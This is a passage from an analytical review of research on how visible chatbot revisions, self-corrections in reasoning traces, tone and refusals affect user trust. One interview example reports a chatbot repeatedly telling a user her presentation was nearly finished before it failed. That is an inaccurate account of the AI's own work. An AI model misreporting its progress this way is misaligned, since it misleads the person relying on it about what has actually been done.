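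None of this measures trust directly. The nearest evidence is an experiment in Bluvstein and colleagues' web appendix, in which 301 people imagined contacting their phone company and saw a screenshot of the agent's greeting. Those who saw a corrected typing error were more willing to look into an offer that the agent recommended (3.88 against 3.41 out of 7) and to deal with the same agent again (4.66 against 3.72). These are stated intentions, but they suggest more reliance and less disengagement. However, corrected errors made no statistically significant difference to how competent the agent seemed in two live chats. Competence ratings were 5.24 with corrected errors and 5.12 without any errors when the agent was a program, and 5.10 and 4.87 when the agents were human.

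A typing error probably does little harm to trust because it looks like a slip of the finger. The mistaken letters were next to the right ones on the keyboard, and everyone has hit a wrong key. The error doesn't show whether the agent knows its subject, and a reader who sees "helo" still understands the message. But a false claim about a dose does call the chatbot's knowledge into question, and the reader may already have acted on it. Bluvstein and colleagues say it is unclear whether incorrect information would produce the same effect.

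In Zhou and Hu's pilot, participants took the self-editing as a sign of intelligence and of an ability to correct errors, although the edits were random. This is a reason for caution about any effect of this kind.

### Showing improvement and announcing it

People seem to judge machines harshly partly because they assume that machines don't learn. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022), in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, found in seven studies that people avoided algorithms that had made mistakes because they thought algorithms could not learn from them. Pointing out that an algorithm could learn made people more willing to use it. Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues (2025), in *No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI*, found that 905 participants' preference for humans over AI shrank when both were improving, in fields from tattoo design to law. A visible correction could have the same effect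 if users see it as learning, as some of Drew's users did.

Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Watch Me Improve*, measured what people did when they saw an algorithm improve. They asked 452 participants to play the manager of a call centre and forecast the number of calls on a given day. Some participants first completed eight practice rounds in which they saw an advisor's forecasts and then the true figures. In the ninth round, which carried a bonus for accuracy, every participant made a forecast, saw the advisor's, and could revise their own. The researchers calculated how far each person moved towards the advice:

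weight of advice = (final forecast − first forecast) ÷ (advisor's forecast − first forecast)

Someone who first estimates 5,000 calls, sees advice of 6,000 and settles on 5,750 has given the advice a weight of 750 ÷ 1,000, or 75%. The researchers told participants that the advisor was either prediction software or a human expert.

| What participants had seen of the advisor | Weight given to software | Weight given to a human |
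|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| Errors that stayed about the same | 39.9% | 64.2% |
| Errors that shrank | 63.6% | 54.9% |

Seeing the software make errors nearly halved its influence, and seeing the errors shrink restored most of the loss. The improving advisor had a higher mean error than the other advisor (6.3% against 5.5%) because its error started at 12.0%. By the eighth round, both were off by 4.5%. Participants were therefore responding to the trend. The human advisor gained no influence by improving, perhaps because people already expect humans to learn.

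This is good evidence about reliance but only indirect evidence about visible revision, because the software never changed a forecast it had already given. Its later forecasts were more accurate, and participants could check each one against the real figure.

*Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) compared how an AI's improved accuracy and its messages to users affected trust. The 300 participants judged an AI's labels for pictures of shapes or animals. Some of the shapes and animals were familiar, such as a rectangle or a cat, and others were obscure or invented, so participants could spot the AI's mistakes only on the familiar ones. The AI was accurate at first, then inaccurate, then accurate again. Before the last phase, it apologised, denied responsibility, promised to do better, announced that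 its model had been updated, or displayed no message.

When the AI became accurate again without any message, users regained only part of the trust they had lost. When an update was announced, trust rose above its starting level. An apology was the next most effective message, followed by a promise, while a denial did worse than no message at all. The update was itself only a message, and the AI's accuracy rose by the same amount in every group. The result is therefore weak support for Sen and Lee, who cite it as evidence that showing improvement works better than talking about it. Pareek and colleagues found that people regained more trust when the improvement came with a technical explanation. They did not test an announcement without any real improvement, so the experiment doesn't establish how much the words would have achieved alone.

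When the AI began to mislabel pictures of familiar things, participants also became less willing to accept its labels for unfamiliar ones, which they could not judge themselves. A chatbot user who notices a correction on a topic they know well might likewise adjust their trust in its answers on topics they cannot check.

A single correction is much weaker evidence of improvement than what Berger and colleagues' participants saw. They could judge a trend from eight forecasts and eight true figures. The parent has one wrong interval and one right one, a few seconds apart. This shows that the system caught an error, but the same model that wrote "every two hours" will answer the next question. The participant who thought that Drew was updating its sources had inferred improvement from a correction that the researchers had planned in advance.

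## The view that visible revision creates trust that is not deserved

The participant who thought Drew was updating its sources trusted the chatbot more because of a false belief. According to the second view, visible revision often increases trust for false reasons. Sen and Lee's participants took self-correction as a sign of honesty, and people who think a chatbot is honest and careful may stop checking its answers.

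Suppose the chatbot had started with the right interval, six hours, and then changed it to two. A parent who doesn't know the right interval would see much the same thing as before, one figure corrected to another. If seeing a correction makes the parent trust the new figure more, it will do so whether that figure is right or wrong. Here, the parent would be more confident in a dangerous dose than if the chatbot had said two hours from the start.

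People usually dislike admitting mistakes, so a person's correction is some evidence of care. A chatbot can display the same words without any care. January Labs' library can insert such words by a fixed rule. Zhou and Hu's participants took random edits as a sign of intelligence.

The view depends on how strongly users respond to the appearance of checking, and on how well that appearance predicts a correct answer. Most of the evidence on both comes from reasoning traces, the working that some models write before they answer. Traces often contain self-corrections, but these at most resemble corrections appended to an answer, because the earlier text stays on screen. They also differ from appended corrections in that the model usually makes them before the user has received an answer.

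### How often people accept wrong answers

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited high-school graduates who could follow a scientific explanation but mostly could not solve the study's problems themselves. Each participant saw eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Four of the answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned $0.25 for every correct judgement.

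The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five displays. One group saw only the answer. The other four groups each saw the answer with either the full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it. A second model wrote the arguments after DeepSeek R1 had answered, so they did not show how R1 had reached its answer.

False trust is the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

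false trust = wrong answers judged correct ÷ all answers judged correct

Someone who accepts five answers, two of them wrong, has a false trust rate of 40%. Accepting answers at random would give a rate of about 50%, because half of all the answers were wrong.

| What people saw with the answer | False trust | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% |
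| Reasoning trace | 41.9% | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 43.6% | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 43.9% | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 40.9% | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The position paper *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) cites this study as evidence that seeing the reasoning makes people accept more wrong answers. Much the same claim appears in the study's abstract, but the figures for reasoning traces don't support it. People who saw the trace accepted wrong answers at almost the same rate as people who saw only the answer, and they accepted many more of the right ones. False trust was highest when people saw no reasoning, which the researchers attributed to participants knowing too little to judge an answer without it.

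The differences are also small for a study of this size. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so chance could produce a gap of roughly 14 points between two groups. The only larger difference is the 14.6-point increase in right answers accepted with a full trace. The researchers report no significance tests for these rates.

The participants' opinions of the reasoning give the view better support. After each problem, they said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. When they found a full trace helpful, they accepted the answer as correct 87% of the time. The published rates imply that they accepted about 84% of the wrong answers and 89% of the right ones, so they could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted only 36% of the answers, and their judgments were right 67% of the time, compared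 with 56% when they found it helpful.

However, participants gave this opinion after judging the answer, so some may have called the reasoning helpful because they had already accepted the answer. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) makes this more plausible. In that study, people's trust depended most on whether they agreed with the model's output, even when its reasoning was flawed, and people who missed the flaws still reported high trust.

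Showing people arguments for and against an answer reduced false trust the most. They accepted more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones than people who saw only the answer. The arguments did not make them more suspicious overall, since both groups judged 57.3% of all answers correct. Palod and colleagues compare the display to peer review, in which an editor weighs a paper's strengths against its weaknesses.

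The opposing argument may also help by giving people a specific step to check. In one example, the model's answer to a definite integral was right, and the argument against it identified a step where a sign error would lead to another of the multiple-choice options. But the second model had instructions to argue against every answer, so an objection was not evidence that the answer was wrong. The advantage also disappeared for problems that participants said they could not solve, where false trust was 45.9% with both arguments and 43.9% with the trace. The parent asking about a painkiller probably can't work out the answer alone either.

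The study did not separate traces with self-corrections from those without. The trace for the integral shows why this would have been useful. The model checks whether a rule it has used is always valid, and then derives the rule. Near the end it writes "But wait" again, this time to decide how to format the letter of its answer. Both passages look like checking, but only the first concerns whether the answer is right.

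### Backtracking as a signal of correctness

A model backtracks when it returns to an earlier step to check or change it. If answers with visible backtracking were much more likely to be right, users would have good reason to trust them more.

Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, examined 15,282 responses from 15 small models. Some were "thinking" models, trained to write long traces, and the rest were comparison models without that training. Thinking models corrected themselves in 21–55% of their responses, depending on the test, and comparison models in 3–15%. To see whether the corrections went with right answers, the researchers calculated what they call lift:

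lift = accuracy when the behaviour is present − accuracy when it is absent

Answers with a self-correction were right more often than answers without one, by 12.4 percentage points in models that handle only text and 20.1 points in models that also handle images. A self-correction therefore gives a user only a weak reason to expect a right answer. If 60% of answers without a self-correction were right, a 12-point difference would mean that 72% of self-corrected answers were right, and a user who accepted all of them would accept 28 wrong answers in every hundred.

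The signal also seems to weaken as models get larger. In one family of image-reading models, the lift fell from 30.0 points in the smallest model to 5.9 in the largest (32 billion parameters). The largest thinking model still corrected itself in 61.3% of its responses. If this trend continues in the much larger models behind popular chatbots, users would see many self-corrections but learn little from them about the answer.

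Nyandwi and colleagues explain that a self-correction can mean that the model has recovered from a mistake, or simply that it made one. Among responses with a reasoning error, those with a self-correction were 39 points more likely to end in the right answer. Responses with no errors were nearly all right anyway, so a correction could add little. The labels may also be biased, because the model that identified self-corrections had been given the right answers and may have identified them more readily in responses that reached the right answer.

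*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) reaches a less favourable conclusion, that changes of direction in the middle of a trace are rare and generally go with lower accuracy. It counted any change of approach, whereas Nyandwi and colleagues counted revisions of a particular step or claim. Difficulty may also matter, since a model that keeps changing its approach is often working on a problem it cannot solve. When Nyandwi and colleagues compared eight responses to the same question from one small thinking model, those with a self-correction were 27 points more accurate. That comparison controls for differences between questions, but a user normally sees only one response and doesn't know how hard the question was for the model.

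Much visible backtracking doesn't change the answer. In an example from *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek R1 works out how much more money a girl needs for a $100 wallet. She has $50 and will receive $15 from her parents and $30 from her grandparents, so she needs $5. The model finds this quickly, then adds the figures again, rereads the question and sets up an equation, and gets $5 each time.

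In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied more than 9,400 reasoning traces from three 32-billion-parameter models. They counted answer proposals, meaning sentences where the model arrives at an answer and could plausibly stop. The average trace contained about eight proposals, but around 87% of traces contained only one distinct answer, which the model proposed repeatedly. After a proposal that wasn't the last, the next word was "Wait", "But", "Hmm" or something similar at least half the time.

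A check that confirms an answer can still be worthwhile. Cheng and colleagues tested how much the repeated checks mattered by changing the models' internal activity. They had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9 after each proposal, then calculated the difference between its average internal activity in high-confidence and low-confidence cases. Adding this difference back while the model was working made it behave more confidently. It then made about four fewer proposals and wrote about 1,300 fewer tokens, with little loss of accuracy. Users who found those extra checks reassuring would have been trusting text that made little difference to the answer.

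Kambhampati and colleagues go further, arguing that words such as "wait" and "aha" imitate how people write when they work something out, and that readers are wrong to take them as signs of a change inside the model. Cheng and colleagues' results count against the strongest version of this claim, because the same adjustment that raised a model's stated confidence also made it less likely to write "wait". The word therefore has some connection to the model's confidence, but that does not make it a good guide to whether the answer is right.

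Backtracking looks more useful in a model that reasons without writing anything. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) studied a 3.5-billion-parameter model that processes a question by passing it through the same layers repeatedly. They gave it 260 multiple-choice questions and recorded which of four options it favoured after each of 30 passes. Asked how biologists classify starfish, it first favoured "fish" and later switched to the right answer, "echinoderm". The model reversed itself like this in 32% of cases, and its accuracy was 34% higher in those cases than in the rest.

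The findings differ mainly because the researchers counted different things. Cui and Ye counted a reversal only if one option led for at least three passes and a different one then led for at least three and became the final answer. The girl's wallet would not have qualified, because the model never favoured any answer but $5. Most of the backtracking that Cheng and colleagues found is of that kind. Cui and Ye also point out that a written trace has to be readable as well as useful, while their model had no reader. Their questions were short and their model was small, so the result may not apply to a modern chatbot.

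Even among these real reversals, only 52% ended on the right answer. In 72% of them, the model abandoned the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, which suggests that it was correcting a superficial first guess. A chatbot that rewrites "two hours" as "six hours" has also changed its answer, so the rewrite may be more informative than a trace full of rechecks. That would justify preferring the new figure to the old one, but it gives the parent much less reason to trust the new figure more than an answer that never changed.

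### Trust from speed and tone

If users respond to how careful an answer looks, changing its presentation should affect their judgement even when the content stays the same. Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025), in *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, asked 297 people to imagine they were writing with an AI tool. Each person saw the tool continue ten passages. The text appeared slowly (160 words a minute), at medium speed (600), fast (6,000), backwards from the last letter, or with its letters in random order. The researchers paired texts and display styles at random, and participants rated each result from −2 to 2.

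| How the text appeared | Trustworthiness | Quality of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Medium | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Fast | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Backwards | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| Random order | 0.39 | 0.61 |

Speed made no significant difference to trust as long as the text appeared in the normal order. But people rated the quality of the writing slightly and significantly higher at medium speed than in the other four styles. One participant said that slow text gave an "illusion" of more computing power and so of a more accurate response. Another thought that the fast versions often lacked depth, although speed was unrelated to the passages' content.

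Zhou and colleagues warn that a writing tool that backspaced at random to imitate typing could seem thoughtful and trustworthy, and so lead people to accept its text. They did not test this. When they tested backwards and random text, one participant thought the tool seemed to be malfunctioning, which suggests the opposite effect. Text that vanishes in front of the user could give the same impression, but backspacing may be less likely to do so because it is a more familiar human action than writing from the last letter to the first.

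In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) varied a chatbot's tone. They gave 199 people six difficult factual questions, each with four options, and showed them the chatbot's answers, half of which were right. Some participants had a neutral chatbot, and the others had a warm one that gave the same answers with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!" Everyone could check the answers elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

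When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that people agreed with it were about twice as high for the warm version, a statistically significant effect (p = 0.030). The researchers conclude that warmth encourages over-reliance. But the estimated effect was almost as large when the chatbot was right, where it narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057), and it also missed significance for all answers combined (p = 0.077). The simplest reading is that warmth may have made people somewhat more agreeable in general. This still fits the second view, that trust should rise for right and wrong answers alike.

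Warmth did not significantly reduce accuracy, even on the questions where the chatbot was wrong. Each question had four options, so someone who rejected a wrong answer could easily choose another wrong one. Agreeing with the chatbot more often therefore would not necessarily lead to many fewer right answers.

Warmth also did not significantly affect whether people checked. That depended mostly on the person, with 82 participants visiting ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 doing so for none. People who generally trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. If visible corrections work the same way as warmth, they would mainly mislead people who weren't going to check.

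### When repeated checking raises doubts

Repeated checking makes some users suspicious. Felder and colleagues built ReTrace to turn long reasoning traces into charts that group the steps by purpose. They tested it with 18 people, who each studied three of DeepSeek R1's traces, one as plain text and two as different charts. Rechecking and refining made up 65% of the steps for a simple sum and 88% for a question about dates in a short passage. One participant was surprised by how long the model spent re-evaluating, and another noticed that it had already solved all three problems before the rechecking began.

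Some participants said that the repeated self-checks and hesitations made them more doubtful. Most of the others said they became more confident because the charts helped them understand the reasoning, so their comments don't show that the checks reassured them. Felder and colleagues don't say how many people were in each group. The problems were easy enough for participants to check themselves, and in each format at least 16 of the 18 judged correctly whether the model's answer was right. The experiment therefore can't show whether the doubters would have been better at spotting wrong answers.

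Nyandwi and colleagues' results suggest that users have more reason to doubt a response when the model expresses uncertainty than when it corrects itself. In their text-only models, responses that expressed uncertainty were 13.9 points less accurate than those that did not, while responses with a self-correction were 12.4 points more accurate than those without one. A user who became warier with every correction would therefore be adjusting trust in the wrong direction.

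Users may struggle to make this distinction while reading. People who read the plain text in the ReTrace experiment misjudged the share of steps spent on rechecking by a median of 14.6 percentage points. With the charts, which displayed the share directly, the median error was 0.3 points. In an earlier trial with four experts, one asked for a way to tell whether the model was repeating its work or trying an alternative. A display that marked which checks had changed the answer would give users better grounds for trust than long text that looks careful.

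## The view that visible revision drives users away

According to the third view, visible revisions often lead users to close the tab, or at least to use the chatbot less. A revision interrupts their reading and shows them an error they might have missed. If it deletes text, it can also look as if the provider has something to hide. The people who grew doubtful while reading a model's repeated self-checks kept reading because they were taking part in an experiment, but ordinary users can leave.

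### Learning about an error

Some of the people Ryser and colleagues surveyed lost trust during the survey because it showed them an example of a hallucination. One wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure", although the example had nothing to do with this person's own questions. A visible revision could have the same effect, and it would reveal an error in an answer the user had asked for.

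The best-known evidence that people abandon a machine after seeing it make mistakes predates modern chatbots. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to act as business school admissions officers and predict how each applicant would rank among their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. One group first saw 15 of the model's predictions alongside the true results, a second made 15 predictions and then saw the true results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay for ten more applicants would depend on their own predictions or the model's.

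Choosing the model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own predictions, but people who had seen the model's results were significantly less likely to choose it. Those who had seen no results rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5, compared with 2.49 for those who had seen only the model's results. Seeing their own results, which were worse, did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves.

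In two further experiments, participants predicted how US states ranked for airline passengers, and the model's errors were about half as large as theirs. Seeing its results still made people less likely to choose it. Across all five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of results saw the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to choose it. When the researchers counted only these people, the effect remained significant in three of the four experiments where they could test it.

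These experiments support the third view because people moved to a worse source after seeing a better one make mistakes. But the experiments were designed so that the alternative was worse, and leaving does harm only if the user ends up with a less reliable source. A parent who gives up on the chatbot may turn to the leaflet in the medicine packet, which is a better source for the correct dose.

The model in these experiments also never corrected itself. Participants learned about its errors from the true results, so the experiments show that errors reduce trust, but not how a correction would affect it. In Berger and colleagues' call-centre experiment, software also lost influence when people saw its errors, but regained most of it when the errors shrank.

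### Whether the aversion lasts

Later experiments suggest that aversion can fade if people keep using the algorithm. In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, by Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, 87 people played managers of a flood protection organisation. In each of ten rounds, they forecast a river's level, saw advice, and could revise their forecast, which set the height of a sandbag wall. The advice in the first round was badly wrong, and following it cost participants 30% of their starting money, but the later advice was good. All participants saw the same advice, but some thought it came from an algorithm and others thought it came from an expert.

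The researchers expected the bad advice to hurt the algorithm more than the expert, and found no evidence that it did. Over the later rounds, people increased their use of the algorithm's advice more than their use of the expert's. The experiment was small, so it could have missed a modest initial aversion. Ortner found a similar recovery in games of Rock–Paper–Scissors, where players underused an algorithm's advice, especially after early errors, but came to rely on it more.

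Participants in such experiments have to stay until the end, so they see the good advice that follows the bad. A chatbot user who leaves after one revision never sees the later answers that might have restored their trust. The recovery of trust in these experiments is evidence against the idea that people permanently reject a machine after one error, but it doesn't show that people who are free to leave will stay long enough for their trust to recover.

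People's harsher judgement of algorithms may also depend on what they consider normal. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, described a college where either a human officer or an algorithm had screened applications for the past ten years. One of the two then failed to identify 16 of 30 students who would not graduate. The 594 participants rated how serious and worrying the errors were, from 1 to 6:

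| The college's usual method | Rating of human errors | Rating of algorithm errors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human officer | 4.23 | 5.01 | 0.78 |
| Algorithm | 4.60 | 4.91 | 0.31 |

The bias against the algorithm shrank by more than half when the algorithm was described as the usual method. Most of the change came from people judging the human more harshly, since the algorithm's rating fell by only 0.10. The description had a stronger effect on which method people recommended for the future, and sometimes turned them against the human. People who already ask a chatbot most of their questions may therefore be less inclined to switch to a person after an error, even if the error bothers them just as much.

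Small changes in presentation can also make people more willing to use an algorithm. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025), which reports five studies with 1,167 participants, found that people used algorithms more when a label described them as learning. These results concern forecasts and advice on finance and health, and no participant saw an answer change.

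Experiments show that people's willingness to use generative AI falls gradually as it makes more errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants bid an average of $0.27 to use an AI tool that had made one error, $0.24 after three errors and $0.21 after five, a total drop of 22%. Because the comparison starts at one error, it doesn't show how the first error affected bids, and a single visible revision may be the first error a user notices.

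People may even keep relying on an AI too much after learning that its advice is bad. In the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, some participants received feedback showing that the AI's advice was consistently unhelpful. Their reliance fell but generally stayed above the level expected by chance, except among people who were already very confident in their own answer, whose reliance fell to 21%. The parent has no confident answer of their own, so a single correction seems unlikely to end their reliance on the chatbot.

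### Interrupting the reader

A visible revision can annoy readers even if they don't see it as an error. Live captions are a useful test because they change often and viewers expect them to. In *Modeling and Improving Text Stability in Live Captions*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues had 123 people watch 30-second video clips whose captions flickered by different amounts. They measured flicker by comparing the brightness of successive video frames. Unlike erasure, which counts deleted words, this measure also detects text that jumps to another line without changing.

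More flicker was associated with more eye fatigue (a correlation of 0.36), more distraction (0.33) and less comfort (−0.29). The correlations were modest but statistically significant. The researchers then tested a method that changes as little as possible on the screen. It keeps the existing line breaks and replaces a word only if the new one has a clearly different meaning, so it would leave "disney land" alone when the speech recogniser changed it to "Disneyland". When this method was combined with smooth scrolling and fading, people rated the captions significantly better than the raw ones on five of six questions, all except how easily they could follow the video.

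The study did not measure trust or comprehension. Captions also change continually, while a chatbot answer normally changes once, so chatbot users are unlikely to feel the same fatigue. They could still lose their place, particularly if a rewrite near the top of the answer moves the text below it.

Avoiding flicker often means delaying the text. *Comprehension of Subtitles from Re-Translating Simultaneous Speech Translation* (Javorský, Macháček and Bojar, 2022) compared flicker with delay. Fourteen Czech speakers watched German recordings with machine-translated subtitles and then answered questions about the content. For two of the videos, some viewers saw subtitles that appeared immediately and kept changing, while others saw subtitles that appeared later in their final form.

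| Viewers' knowledge of German | Correct answers with immediate, changing subtitles | Correct answers with delayed, stable subtitles |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary to upper intermediate | 59% | 40% |
| None or beginner | 30% | 34% |

As the researchers had expected, viewers who knew some German did better with the changing subtitles, and the others did slightly better with the stable ones. Viewers who know some German listen to the speaker and look at the subtitles when they get stuck, so they need the text quickly. Viewers who know no German have to read everything, so they can accept a delay but want text that doesn't change.

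Neither difference between the two displays was statistically significant, and the figures for German speakers come from only three viewings with changing subtitles and four with stable ones. If the pattern is real, it suggests that visible revision is hardest on people who depend entirely on the text. The parent depends on the chatbot's answer much as a viewer who doesn't speak German depends on the subtitles. A pharmacist who asked the same question could check the first figure against their own knowledge and might prefer to see it sooner.

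Across all the recordings, flicker made little difference to comprehension. Viewers answered 33% of questions correctly with changing subtitles in the preferred layout, and 36% with an artificial version that had neither flicker nor delay. When they could reread the translation at leisure, they answered 59% correctly. Chatbot users can normally reread an answer too, but not once it has been deleted, so deletion could harm understanding more than flicker did in this experiment.

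### When deletion looks like concealment

A provider has an obvious reason to correct a wrong dose, but users saw no such reason when DeepSeek's chatbot deleted its answers on politically sensitive subjects in January 2025. They had just watched the chatbot answer a question, so its stock message that the question was beyond its scope was hard to believe. Reporters and users took the deletions as censorship.

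The deletion revealed more than a refusal from the start would have. A user could have taken a refusal to mean that the model had no information on the subject, but the deletion showed that the model could answer and that something else had stopped it. It also drew attention to the sentences that had disappeared. Streaming an answer and then deleting it is an unusually conspicuous method for a provider that wants to withhold information quietly.

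Press accounts show how reporters interpreted the deletions, but they don't measure users' trust. Reporters tend to choose questions that test a chatbot's limits, while someone who uses it to write code may never see a deletion. Meyer's article on the censorship also called DeepSeek the hottest new AI chatbot, so the deletions didn't stop people from trying it. Its popularity doesn't show how many of them came back, or whether they trusted its other answers less. The accounts also describe the app in January 2025. A provider can change its output check at any time, so the accounts don't show how DeepSeek behaves now.

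### Refusals before any text appears

Experiments on refusals measure some of the reactions that the press accounts leave out. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people to rate chatbot responses to requests that could be innocent or harmful, such as how to recover deleted messages from a phone. They gave participants an innocent or a malicious motive to imagine for each request. The chatbot either answered fully or withheld information in one of four ways: it refused flatly, refused with a reason, offered a safer topic, or gave a deliberately vague answer without saying it was holding anything back.

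The researchers estimated how far each kind of refusal moved people's ratings from those for a full answer. Adding these effects to the ratings for a full answer gives the following scores out of 7:

| Response | Likely to keep using the chatbot | Frustration | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.49 | 2.30 | 5.35 |
| Deliberately vague answer | 4.28 | 3.41 | 4.41 |
| Refusal with a reason | 3.30 | 4.61 | 4.25 |
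| Offer of a safer topic | 3.24 | 4.57 | 3.58 |
| Flat refusal | 2.51 | 5.15 | 2.72 |

A flat refusal cut people's stated willingness to continue by almost three points, the clearest support in these experiments for the idea that a safety intervention can drive users away. The imagined motive made very little difference. People even reacted better when the chatbot fully answered a malicious request than when it refused, so their displeasure is a poor guide to whether a refusal was right.

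People rated the vague answer about as transparent as the refusal that gave a reason, although the vague answer hid that it was withholding anything. They seem to have penalised concealment only when they could see it. A deletion is concealment that users can plainly see, which suggests they would react strongly to it. But a provider that avoided this reaction by giving vague answers would gain trust it had not earned.

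Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, studied the effect of mixing refusals with ordinary answers. They gave 599 people 18 general questions each, on subjects such as health and law. The AI refused zero, two or four times. Half of its other answers were correct and half were hallucinated, and they appeared with a typewriter effect. Some refusals came with a reason, either that the AI had found too little information or that its information conflicted.

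People were least satisfied with the refusals. They preferred even hallucinated answers, which they rated as less accurate than the correct ones. When the AI refused only twice, giving a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5. When it refused four times, giving a reason raised satisfaction only from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant. Explaining a deletion might likewise help when deletions are occasional, but help less if the explanation appeared in every conversation.

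Despite these low scores, refusals did not significantly change people's overall rating of the AI, which covered trust, competence and intention to use it again. The apparent conflict with Zheng and colleagues' result may be due to timing. Immediately after each response, Zheng and colleagues asked people whether they would continue, while Nahar and colleagues asked about the system once, after participants had received at least 14 answers. A user could be angry when an answer is deleted but, if they keep using the chatbot, still think well of it later.

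People with a strong need for definite answers, as measured by a questionnaire, rated the AI that never refused 0.41 points higher than the ones that did. Participants also judged the answers of an AI that sometimes refused to be no more accurate than those of an AI that always answered. This is evidence against the idea that visible restraint alone will raise trust in what remains on the screen.

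In both experiments, the system refused without first showing part of an answer. A refusal after partial text could provoke a stronger reaction, because users lose something they had begun to read and know the system could produce it. "I couldn't find sufficient relevant information", one of the reasons Nahar and colleagues tested, would sound false to someone who had just seen half an answer disappear. Zheng and colleagues also found that people's ratings depended most on whether a response matched their expectations, and a half-written answer leads people to expect the rest. However, people rated the match and their satisfaction in the same survey, so general annoyance could have lowered both.

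The reaction could also be milder, because a user who reads the useful part before it disappears gets more than a flat refusal would give them. Their experience may be closer to getting a vague answer, which people disliked least among the refusals. The reaction could therefore depend on how much the user read, which neither experiment varied.

### Saying one will leave, and leaving

Ratings of future use measure intentions, and comments in *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of how chatbots apologise, give a rough idea of how common such intentions are after an error. After a hallucination, 17.5% of comments expressed distrust and 15.5% mentioned changing how the person would use AI. After a factual error, the figures were 9.2% and 8.7%. People who change how they use AI may keep using it but check its answers more often, which is a sensible response.

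One of Ryser and colleagues' participants wondered whether they would stop using ChatGPT, while another had become suspicious but used it as much as before. A provider that tracked only usage would not have noticed the second person's loss of trust.

*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) found that errors, even serious ones, did not significantly change how people used AI if they felt it had given them more control over their lives. One interviewee, Rhonda, relied on a chatbot to prepare a presentation. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before her meeting. She kept using it because it had earlier helped her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult. Another interviewee, a medical student, laughed off an invented figure in investment advice he had received. Someone who has gained little from a chatbot has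 less reason to put up with it deleting an answer, and is less likely to appear in a study of people who use AI.

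## Do users object to the change or to the error behind it?

When a chatbot replaces "two hours" with "six hours", the parent learns that the first answer was wrong and sees the chatbot contradict itself. The first and third views differ partly on which of these lowers trust. A provider can protect trust by hiding its revisions if people object to the contradiction. But if they object to the error, correcting it protects trust, while leaving it in place only delays the damage until they discover it.

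Weather forecasters also have to decide whether to revise what they have told the public. On a Wednesday in October 2016, they warned that historic winds would hit western Washington State that Saturday. By late Friday an extreme storm looked less likely, but they did not immediately tell the public. The extreme winds never came, and critics across the country called the forecast a gross exaggeration. In *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*, Burgeno and Joslyn (2020) describe the delay as an attempt to preserve trust by staying consistent, and say it may have harmed trust instead. They ran three experiments comparing how changed forecasts and wrong forecasts affect trust.

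### Snow forecasts that changed

Students at the University of Washington advised schools on whether to close on a Wednesday because of snow. In each of 24 rounds, they saw a forecast from Monday and another from Tuesday, for example 4 inches and then 6. They were told to advise closing if they expected at least 6 inches. They lost 2 points each time they advised closing and 6 points each time they advised staying open and at least 6 inches fell, and they could exchange leftover points for cash. They rated their trust on a six-point scale after each forecast, and again after learning how much snow had fallen.

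The researchers called a pair of forecasts inconsistent if Tuesday's differed from Monday's, and inaccurate if Tuesday's differed from the actual snowfall. The main rounds included every combination of consistency and accuracy equally often. Inaccurate forecasts in these rounds were always off by 2 inches and on the wrong side of the 6-inch threshold, so anyone who followed them gave the wrong advice.

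In the first experiment, people who knew the outcome rated accurate forecasts 3.35 on average and inaccurate ones 2.93. The gap between consistent and inconsistent forecasts was smaller, 3.21 against 3.07. The researchers expressed these gaps as Cohen's d, which allows comparisons between experiments:

d = difference between two averages ÷ standard deviation

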